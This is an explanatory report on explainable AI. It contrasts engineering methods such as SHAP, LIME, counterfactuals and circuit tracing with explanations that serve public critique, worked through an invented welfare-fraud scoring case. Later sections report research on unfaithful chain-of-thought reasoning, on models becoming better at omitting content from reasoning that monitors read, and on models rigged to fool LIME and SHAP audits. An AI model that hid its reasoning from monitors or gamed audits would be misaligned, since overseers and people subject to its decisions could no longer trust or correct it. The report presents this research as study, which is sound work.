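# Explaining AI for public critique and democratic participation, compared with technical transparency

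## Background: opaque AI systems and the call to explain them

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and who is investigated for fraud. Many of these systems are hard to understand, even for the people who run them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for showing how a system arrived at an output. Critical theorists, political philosophers and designers have asked for a different kind of explanation, one that helps people criticise the systems that govern them and take part in deciding what happens to those systems. Meeting one demand does not necessarily meet the other, but the two are easy to confuse because they overlap in places and people often use the same words for both.

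### Trained models, and an invented case

Most of these systems contain a trained model, which is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case and outputs another number, such as a probability. The output depends on internal values called parameters, and a model may have a dozen of them or many billions. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of past cases. Engineers choose the data, the type of model and the measure of error, but they do not write the rule that links, say, late paperwork to fraud. Training produces that rule if the past cases contain such a pattern.

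A model can learn a real pattern and still mislead the people who use it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts how a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This matched the data, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past cases would not reveal this problem. Lipton thinks the demand for interpretability generally arises in such situations, where the goal a model was optimised for differs from what matters when people use it.

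A hypothetical city uses a model to look for welfare fraud. The model was trained on old claims, each labelled by whether investigators found fraud. It gives every current claimant a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigates anyone who scores above 0.60. One claimant, who has handed in reports late and shares an address with other people, scores 0.80.

A score of 0.80 does not establish that someone committed fraud. It means an 80% chance of fraud only if about four in five cases with that score have turned out to be fraudulent. The 0.60 threshold does not come from training. Officials chose it, ideally by weighing the money they might recover against the trouble they would cause innocent people.

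### Where the opacity comes from

The claimant may ask why and get no useful answer. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three of the possible reasons: deliberate secrecy by companies or the state, the asker's lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

In the simplest case, secrecy, the city or the firm that sold it the model declines to release the details. It may have a commercial motive or fear that people will game the score. That fear has some basis. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which does not make them any more able to repay. Because this secrecy is a choice, a law or a court can undo it without any new research. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023)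 treats it as a legal trade-off between the public's need to supervise such systems and the security and competition interests that favour keeping them closed.

Even if the city publishes everything, the claimant may be unable to understand it. The usual proposal is education, often called "AI literacy". Larsson and colleagues see promise in this, but warn that relying on literacy can shift the work of scrutiny to individual users, who must then inform themselves, understand the consequences and act, while the organisation that runs the system carries on as before. A claimant under investigation for fraud is in a poor position to study statistics, and would be helped more by someone who can read the documents on their behalf.

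Complexity differs in that it can make a system opaque even to experts. An engineer with full access to a large model can inspect every parameter and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms what they jointly do. Most XAI research addresses this kind of opacity. However, the type of model does not reliably determine how opaque it is. Lipton argues that a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network if it has enough inputs, as can a decision tree if it is deep enough. So the city cannot show that its system is understandable just by announcing that it uses a "simple" kind of model.

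One of these obstacles can also make it hard to tell whether another is present. A supplier's contract may keep secret a model simple enough for a clerk to work through by hand. In that case, the claimant needs a disclosure rule rather than an explanation algorithm.

### Interpretability, explainability and technical transparency

In this report, *interpretability* is the degree to which people, usually experts, can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A system has *explainability* if someone can explain its outputs to someone else. *Technical transparency* is the disclosure of a system's data, design, parameters or computed explanations.

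A system can easily have technical transparency or interpretability without the other. If a city publishes a model's ten million parameters, it has provided technical transparency, but the model is no easier to interpret. A five-line points table is easy to interpret, but the public learns nothing about it if the city keeps it secret.

Lipton further divides the understanding of a model into three kinds, together called "transparency". A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third kind is understanding the training procedure, for instance through a proof that it will always settle on the same solution. Lipton contrasts transparency with *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method accounts for an output after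 the fact. Such an explanation may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions this way, without describing what their brains did.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others treat them as the same thing, often following the intuitions of their own discipline. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledge the inconsistency and use "explainability" as the umbrella term. They define it as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under this definition, explainability depends on the audience, so a system that is explainable to its engineers may not be explainable to anyone else.

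The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which it is now revising, transparency is about what happened in the system, explainability is about how the system made a decision, and interpretability is about why it made that decision, including what the output means to the user. Practitioners, however, tend to associate interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, as 10 of 15 did in the interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). A city council that signs a contract for an "interpretable" system should therefore find out whether it is buying a model its engineers can follow or a system whose outputs make sense to caseworkers.

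### How XAI became a field

The idea of explainable AI is older than the term. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), following earlier work, traces the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy described AI systems that would be transparent by design. Expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, later put explanation into practice. The best known is MYCIN, which suggested treatments for infectious diseases. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN offered "why" and "how" explanations by showing the chain of inferences behind its advice.

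According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers found that physicians would ignore a system's advice unless it came with a rationale. The first attempts to supply one simply described the goals and steps behind the diagnosis, which did not give users what they needed from an explanation. In 1988 Swartout and Moore named this mistake the "Recap as explanation myth". The opacity of modern machine learning was not the problem, since people had written the rules of these systems and the systems could display their own reasoning.

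Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s. The abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, but it became common only after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. DARPA published its call for proposals in 2016 and began its XAI programme in May 2017. By then, machine learning had produced models that performed far better than the old rule-based systems but were much harder to understand.

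The programme aimed to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The word "appropriately" is important because users can trust a system too much as well as too little, and DARPA wanted them to be able to judge when to rely on an output and when to doubt it. The intended users were mostly military. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "future warfighters", and Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data system and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle.

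In DARPA's programme, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan compared people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with an ordinary system that could not give explanations. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later summary by Turek, the programme's manager, reports about 12,700 participants across the user studies. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. It was less clear whether the explanations improved their work, because the task had to be hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading an explanation could get in the way. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging if the goal is for people to doubt the AI when they should.

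The questions that Gunning and Aha want users to be able to ask a system include why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error. These questions all assume that the system is in place and that the user has a job to do with it. Turek divides the audience for explanations into developers, end users (including service members), and policymakers or regulators. The benefit claimant whom a system scores fits none of these groups. This omission is a minor fault in a military research programme, but it matters more because the field grew up around the programme's aims. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit DARPA with turning XAI into a formal research enterprise and bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream. The European Union's data protection law of 2016, which many read as granting a right to explanation,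 gave companies another reason to invest in XAI.

XAI is now a large field, and some of its own researchers are critical of its current state. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve and 11% included a study with users. The figures are approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. They also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that developers have produced new methods faster than they have worked out whom the methods are for.

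### Who wants an explanation, and what for

ISO and IEC include more groups of stakeholders than DARPA did. Their list covers developers, users, auditors, regulators and the "AI subject". In the invented city, at least six parties might want an explanation, and they would use it in quite different ways.

| Who | What they might ask | What they would do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Why did the city pick me, and are its facts about me right? | Correct a mistake, challenge the investigation, or change whatever raised the score |
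| Caseworker | Should I rely on this score for this person? | Pursue the investigation or close the file |
| Engineer | Which inputs drive the scores, and where does the model go wrong? | Repair the model or train it again |
| Auditor | Does the system burden some groups more than others, and does the city follow its own rules? | Report failures and press for remedies |
| Council | Does the system do what the city bought it for, and is 0.60 the right threshold? | Change the system, keep it or cancel it |
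| Voters | Why does the city score claimants at all, and who decided that it should? | Campaign, and vote for or against those responsible |

Suppose the city tells everyone only that late reports and a shared address raised the score. The engineer can start work with that. The claimant can check whether the reports were late. The caseworker learns where to look, but not whether to believe the score. The explanation omits nearly everything that matters to voters, such as why a shared address, which is common among people who cannot afford their own home, should count as a sign of fraud.

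One side of this dispute wants to know how the model works. It has a good argument for starting there, because critics who cannot say what a system does will have trouble showing what is wrong with it. The asthma pattern came to light because someone could see what the model had learned. The other side wants people to be able to question why an institution uses the model and on whose terms. On this view, even a flawless explanation of the 0.80 could leave the city's real choices unexamined, such as the choice to look for fraud by claimants rather than underpayment by the city. David M. Berry takes this second side in proposing that explanation should serve "explainable forms of life". Lipton, a computer scientist, had already moved partway towards it in 2016 by arguing that explanations meant to support a challenge must make falsifiable claims and come with a way to change the decision if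 those claims are shown to be false.

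## What engineers' explanation methods show

The claimant wants to know why the score is 0.80. Engineers have turned this into narrower questions: how much each fact contributed, how the model treats similar people, what would have changed the result, and what happens inside the model as it produces the score. Each question has its own methods, and two methods can give different answers about the same score without either being wrong.

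The invented fraud model shows how, if only two facts about a claimant matter to it. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Late reports | Shared address | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.20 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

The claimant is in the bottom row, and the city investigates anyone who scores above 0.60. Lateness alone adds 0.20 and a shared address alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.60, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this extra 0.30 an interaction.

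### Dividing up the score: SHAP

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to the result. The best-known version is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

The calculation starts from a baseline at which the model knows nothing about the person, here 0.20. It then reveals the facts one at a time and records how far the score moves. If lateness comes first, the score rises by 0.20, and the shared address then adds 0.40. If the address comes first, it adds only 0.10, and lateness then adds 0.50. Since neither order is more correct than the other, SHAP averages them. Lateness gets (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and the shared address gets (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. The two values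 sum to 0.60, which is the score minus the baseline. (That this equals the city's threshold is a coincidence.)

With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

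Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only way of giving each feature one number that has three properties together: the numbers add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. The proof covers only explanations that treat a score as a sum of separate contributions, which the fraud model's score is not, so it does not show that SHAP gives the right explanation.

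Without the lateness, the claimant's score would have been 0.30, but most people told that lateness contributed 0.35 would conclude that the score would have been 0.45. SHAP splits the 0.30 of the score that comes from the combination equally between the two facts, and the resulting values don't show this split. A different model, with scores of 0.20, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.80 in the same four rows, has no interaction between the facts but produces the same SHAP values.

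Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the results. The usual shortcut assumes that features are independent. When they are not, the average includes combinations of values that hardly any real person could have. The number of feature combinations to test also doubles with each added feature, passing a billion at thirty features, so in practice the software either samples them or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to simplify the calculation.

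### Imitating the model nearby: LIME

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one for inputs close to a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the standard method, LIME. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real case. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few features so that a person can read it, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation.

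The claimant has only four possible copies. If each altered fact halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives lateness 0.40 and the shared address 0.30. If all four copies count equally, it gives 0.35 and 0.25, the same as SHAP. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the numbers approach 0.50 and 0.40, which is how far the score falls when one fact changes and the other stays. The model being explained is the same in every case. Somebody has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the claimant will not normally learn that this choice was made.

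With the halved weights, the linear model also puts the claimant at about 0.77 instead of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's contributions need not add up to the actual score, because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb. They derived weights for which the same kind of fit returns Shapley values.

LIME is nonetheless good at finding certain mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the post headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the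 first version, even though it did worse on the web pages. Most of the recruited online workers chose the second after comparing explanations, and they didn't need to know any machine learning to do so.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the model at first, and three still did after seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The model relied on a visible part of the picture, which LIME displays well, so the experiment is better evidence of what LIME can do than of how often it will succeed.

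### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation states what would have produced a different decision, rather than how much each factor contributed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. Their example is a loan applicant earning £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such explanations are straightforward to compute, but whether they give people any real power is a separate question.

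The search holds the model fixed and looks for an altered case, x′, that is as close as possible to the real case, x, and gets the desired output, y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from the desired one, and the second penalizes distance from the real case, measured by d. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one.

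For the claimant, the search has two equally valid results. Removing the late reports lowers the score to 0.30, and removing the shared address lowers it to 0.40, both below 0.60. The city could truthfully write "we would not have investigated you if your reports had been on time", or write the same about the address.

Which of these is nearest depends on the distance measure. If every changed fact counts as one step, they tie. Engineers usually scale each feature by how much it varies in the data, so that a change counts as smaller in a feature that varies more. The search will then return lateness if many claimants file late and few share an address, but the address in a city with crowded housing and punctual claimants. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give the example of two lenders. A year in a job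 is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the lenders might give the same applicant different explanations.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for the closest inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. For one student slightly above average, a plain squared distance lowered the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With a distance scaled to the spread of the data, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. The plain distance gave another student a grade average of −1.6.

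The search also exposed the model's dependence on race, because under every distance they tried, the counterfactuals for the two Black students in the table changed their race to white. If the designers had restricted the search to things a student can change, which seems considerate, race would have dropped out of the answers, and the evidence of discrimination with it. Barocas and colleagues warn that by favouring the easiest changes, a counterfactual can conceal a decision that hinged on an immutable trait. They also observe that the decision maker still chooses what to disclose. A city might well prefer to mention late reports, which sound like the claimant's fault, because citing a shared address would make the decision sound like a penalty for being poor.

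None of these methods can show why the threshold is 0.60 or why the city scores claimants at all. They take both as given, but the explanations they produce depend on the threshold. If it were 0.35, a separate address would no longer have spared the claimant, because the resulting score of 0.40 would still be above it. The explanation would have changed even though the model and the claimant were the same.

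### How faithful the explanations are

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computed. Testing this is difficult because it requires knowing what the model computed, and engineers who already knew that would have little use for the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models simple enough that they could tell which features mattered, each using at most ten features per case. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features, which is a good result, but these models could be understood without LIME.

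For complicated models, researchers often compare explanation methods with one another instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. 22 of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed, meaning that they named different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Participants did not count small numerical differences, such as 0.35 from SHAP and 0.40 from LIME, because nearly all of them regarded the numbers as not comparable between methods.

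Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six explanation methods on four datasets and found it common for many kinds of model. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can disagree and still all be faithful to the model. Lateness "contributed 0.35" and "removing lateness lowers the score by 0.50" are both true of the fraud model, because they measure different things. But a caseworker might see either figure as a bar on a chart labelled "importance". Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something engineers can reduce while training a model.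 A buyer who took agreement as a sign of quality could be looking at the result of that training.

Some of the variation is random noise. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's attributions for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The study also grouped people's ages into brackets to see whether the explanations would change. LIME's seemed stable by one measure, but only, perhaps, because its ordinary noise hid the effect. If the city used LIME, a claimant who asked twice might get two letters with different explanations.

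Afroogh and colleagues identify two more problems. Approximations of a model tend to be least accurate near its decision boundary (scores around 0.60 in the city's case), where an explanation would matter most. Attribution methods can also highlight inputs that have no relationship to the outcome. Suppose one welfare office has a slow mailroom and stamps everything late. A model might use the office code to correct for this, even though fraud is no more common there. An attribution would then list the office among the reasons for the score, which would accurately describe the model but mislead anyone who read it as a fact about fraud.

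An operator can also deliberately make these methods produce misleading explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others on this weakness in LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial cases that often look different from real ones. Slack's team built models that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the artificial ones and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. An auditor who receives only explanations, without access to the model and real data, cannot detect this deception.

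### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that engineers should stop producing such explanations for high-stakes decisions and build models that people can read directly. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of cases, and a claimant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not be enough, because two models can reach the same results from different inputs.

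Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or income. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

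Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts about as well. Because the COMPAS form is so long, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error if staff mistype 1% of the entries. Rudin suspects that such tools survive more for commercial reasons than for their accuracy, since companies can't charge much for a model with three rules.

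Rudin concludes from this that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this policy. It puts the burden of proof on the city or its supplier, which seems right, because a claimant can hardly be expected to build a model to show that a simpler one would have worked.

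The fraud model would pass easily because its four-row table is the whole model, and the city could print it on the back of the letter. A reader would see at once that much of the result comes from the combination of inputs, which the SHAP values concealed. But Rudin's case is much stronger for tables of data than for language, where no readable model comes close to what large language models can do.

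### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of parameters. It has no separate input for a factor such as "late reports". If a city used one to summarise claimants' letters, an attribution method could show which words affected the summary, but not how the model used them.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model's internal parts combine to produce its output. Individual parts are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller neural network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of items from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for using many items at once. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.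 They name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and check the name by turning the feature up or down and watching what the model does.

*Circuit tracing* connects such features into a chain of steps. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, run it on one prompt, and draw a graph of which features influenced which others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers applied this to one of the company's models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a highlighted word, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change to the model and then tested the prediction.

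The same work also reports the method's limits. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They leave out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, a large part of what a language model does. They also include error terms for activity that the substitute did not reproduce.

Results for sparse autoencoders were mixed in 2025 as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that they did worse than a simple linear classifier applied to the model's raw activity. The team then gave the approach lower priority. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that the features are not basic units. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and fame. They also found that larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones missed. The features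 an autoencoder recovers therefore depend partly on the dictionary size its makers choose, much as LIME's explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Leask spoke about moving beyond the technique at *Interpreting intelligent machines?*, a 2025 symposium of the AI Forensics project, where humanities scholars had taken up interpretability for their own purposes.

These methods recover some real parts of a computation, sometimes very precisely, and miss others. Even a complete graph would be hard to explain to the public. Afroogh and colleagues argue that detailed accounts of a complex model are faithful but too hard for most people to follow, while simplified ones are easy to follow but unfaithful. They call this a paradox, which may be too strong, because a simplified account, like a good map, can omit a great deal and still be true. But someone has to check it against the detailed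 account.

### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It is appealing as an explanation because it comes with the answer and is in ordinary language that a caseworker could read without training.

However, nothing guarantees that the text the model produces describes how it reached its answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others, who gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and generated plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic found a milder case through circuit tracing. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and calculated the last digit along another. When asked how it had reached the answer, it output a description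 of carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete, because if a task is too hard for a model to do without intermediate steps, some of the work has to appear in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They say that the check will miss some misbehaviour, and that it is fragile because developers could lose it through their own design decisions.

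During 2026, evidence grew that reading models' written reasoning is a fragile way to monitor them. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control what their written reasoning contained, and treated this limitation as reassuring. In November, the company's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better basic training increased how much models could do without writing anything down, and that later stages of training could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers expect this kind of monitoring to become less dependable as models grow more intelligent.

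The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reached a similar view in December. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the post, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without showing their working, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The tests of leaving content out used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use, as a Chinese news report on the findings points out (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The models also had trouble leaving content out over very long texts.

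These studies concern the supervision of powerful AI systems, but their implication also applies to letters to benefit claimants. A model's written rationale may be worth reading for leads and contradictions, but a city that offers it as the reason for a decision would be vouching for an explanation that the model's developers do not vouch for.

### Why engineers still want these methods

Despite these faults, there is a good case for the methods, much of it unrelated to explaining AI to the public. Engineers use them to find bugs. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. An explanation method that is sometimes wrong can still help with this if it suggests something worth checking, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers. The engineer can then test the suggestion on the model itself.

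Auditors can use these explanation methods in much the same way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) builds a test for unequal treatment from feature attributions and finds it more stable with SHAP than with LIME. Such a test relies on patterns across many people, so noise in one person's explanation matters less than it would in a letter to that person.

Safety researchers have a more pressing reason to want explanations, because AI is harder to oversee if nobody can tell what a model is doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and all three are harder without that understanding. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Winter connects this to public accountability, arguing that making AI more capable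 must not reduce the ability to scrutinise it.

Critics of a system also need to be right about how it works. Rudin's example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so the effect of race in ProPublica's model may have reflected a more complicated effect of age. COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a defendant who repeated the accusation in court would be challenging a calculation that COMPAS does not perform, and the company could easily rebut it.

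ProPublica also reported that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Rudin's objection does not affect that finding. Anyone with the scores and the later arrest records can check it without knowing how COMPAS works.

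## What makes an explanation meaningful to the person who gets it

If the city printed its four-row table, which matches the model perfectly, on the letter to the claimant, they might still reasonably complain that nobody had explained anything. Whether the table explains the investigation depends on what counts as an explanation, a question philosophers debated long before engineers began using the word.

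### Laws and gaps

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to logically derive a description of it from statements that are testable in principle, at least one of which is a general law. One of their examples is an oar that looks bent where it enters the water. The laws of refraction, together with facts about the oar and the water, imply that it will look that way.

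The city can explain the investigation in this form: every claimant with late reports and a shared address scores 0.80, the city investigates everyone who scores above 0.60, and this claimant has late reports and a shared address, so the city investigates them. The "law" here is only a regularity in one piece of software, which the city could change next week, so the likeness to physics is loose. The claimant already knew about the late reports and the flatmates. But they don't know what living with other people has to do with fraud, and they can't learn that from the derivation.

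Michael Scriven, a critic of this view, held that the right explanation is the one that "fills in a particular gap in the understanding" of the person who receives it. This claimant's gap concerns flatmates and fraud, while someone who moved out of a shared flat in the spring needs to know which address the city has on file. Scriven's account explains the complaint about the table better. But it is inconvenient for a city that sends out thousands of letters, because it implies that no single text will explain the decision to everyone and that somebody has to find out what each person does not understand.

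### Product and process

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, whom David-Hillel Ruben quotes, noticed that "explanation" has two meanings. It can refer to an activity, the explanatory process, as when we ask how long an explanation took, who gave it or whether anyone interrupted. It can also refer to a piece of information, the explanatory product, as when we ask whether anyone knows the explanation or whether it is complicated. A SHAP chart is a product, while an hour with a caseworker who has the file open is a process that will probably also leave the claimant with a product.

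Berry argues that the right to explanation in EU data protection law mainly concerns the product, and that this has led designers to seek explanations good enough to provide legal protection and simple enough to show to users. This seems a fair criticism of most XAI research, since few papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample included a study with users. It is a less fair description of the law, which also lets people ask for a human to intervene.

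Canada's immigration department shows that an institution can supply much of the product of explanation without any of the process. The department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident visas by complexity and to automatically approve some applicants' eligibility. Government reviewers praised the model's decision trees as transparent but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the trees because they were easier to explain. It also published the review and an impact assessment, which states that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret.

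Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of which fell into groups specific to this kind of visa. The applicants were guessing at how the system worked. One poster's friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover, with C$1,500 to cover it, and was refused for insufficient funds. The poster asked the forum whether that was not enough. In such threads, other users advise applicants to prove they own property or attach an employer's letter granting leave. Researchers call such home-made accounts of how a system works *folk theories*.

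Das and colleagues do not treat Reddit users as representative of applicants. The department chose an explainable model, but these applicants wanted an explanation of a person's judgement. Officers make all the refusals and do not see the model's rules, so studying the decision tree would not have shown applicants why an officer thought C$1,500 was too little.

### "Why me rather than my neighbour?"

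In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller set out to base XAI on research into how people explain things to one another. According to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that why-questions are contrastive. According to Miller and colleagues in *Explainable AI* (2017), a person who asks why something happened is asking why it happened rather than something else they had expected, which philosophers call the *foil*. People often leave the foil unspoken, but the answer depends on it:

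- Why did the city pick me rather than my neighbour, who is also late with reports but lives alone? The neighbour scores 0.40, and the difference between them is the shared address.
- Why me rather than my flatmate, who is always on time? The flatmate scores 0.30, and the difference is the lateness.
- Why an investigation rather than a phone call? Nothing in the model answers this. The council decided what happens to people above the threshold.

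SHAP gives lateness 0.35 and the address 0.25 whichever comparison the claimant has in mind. A counterfactual explanation does have a foil, or comparison case, but the software sets it (a score below 0.60) and the claimant cannot choose another. This is unfortunate because contrastive questions are often easier to answer than open ones. As Miller and colleagues point out, the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ and can ignore the other causes.

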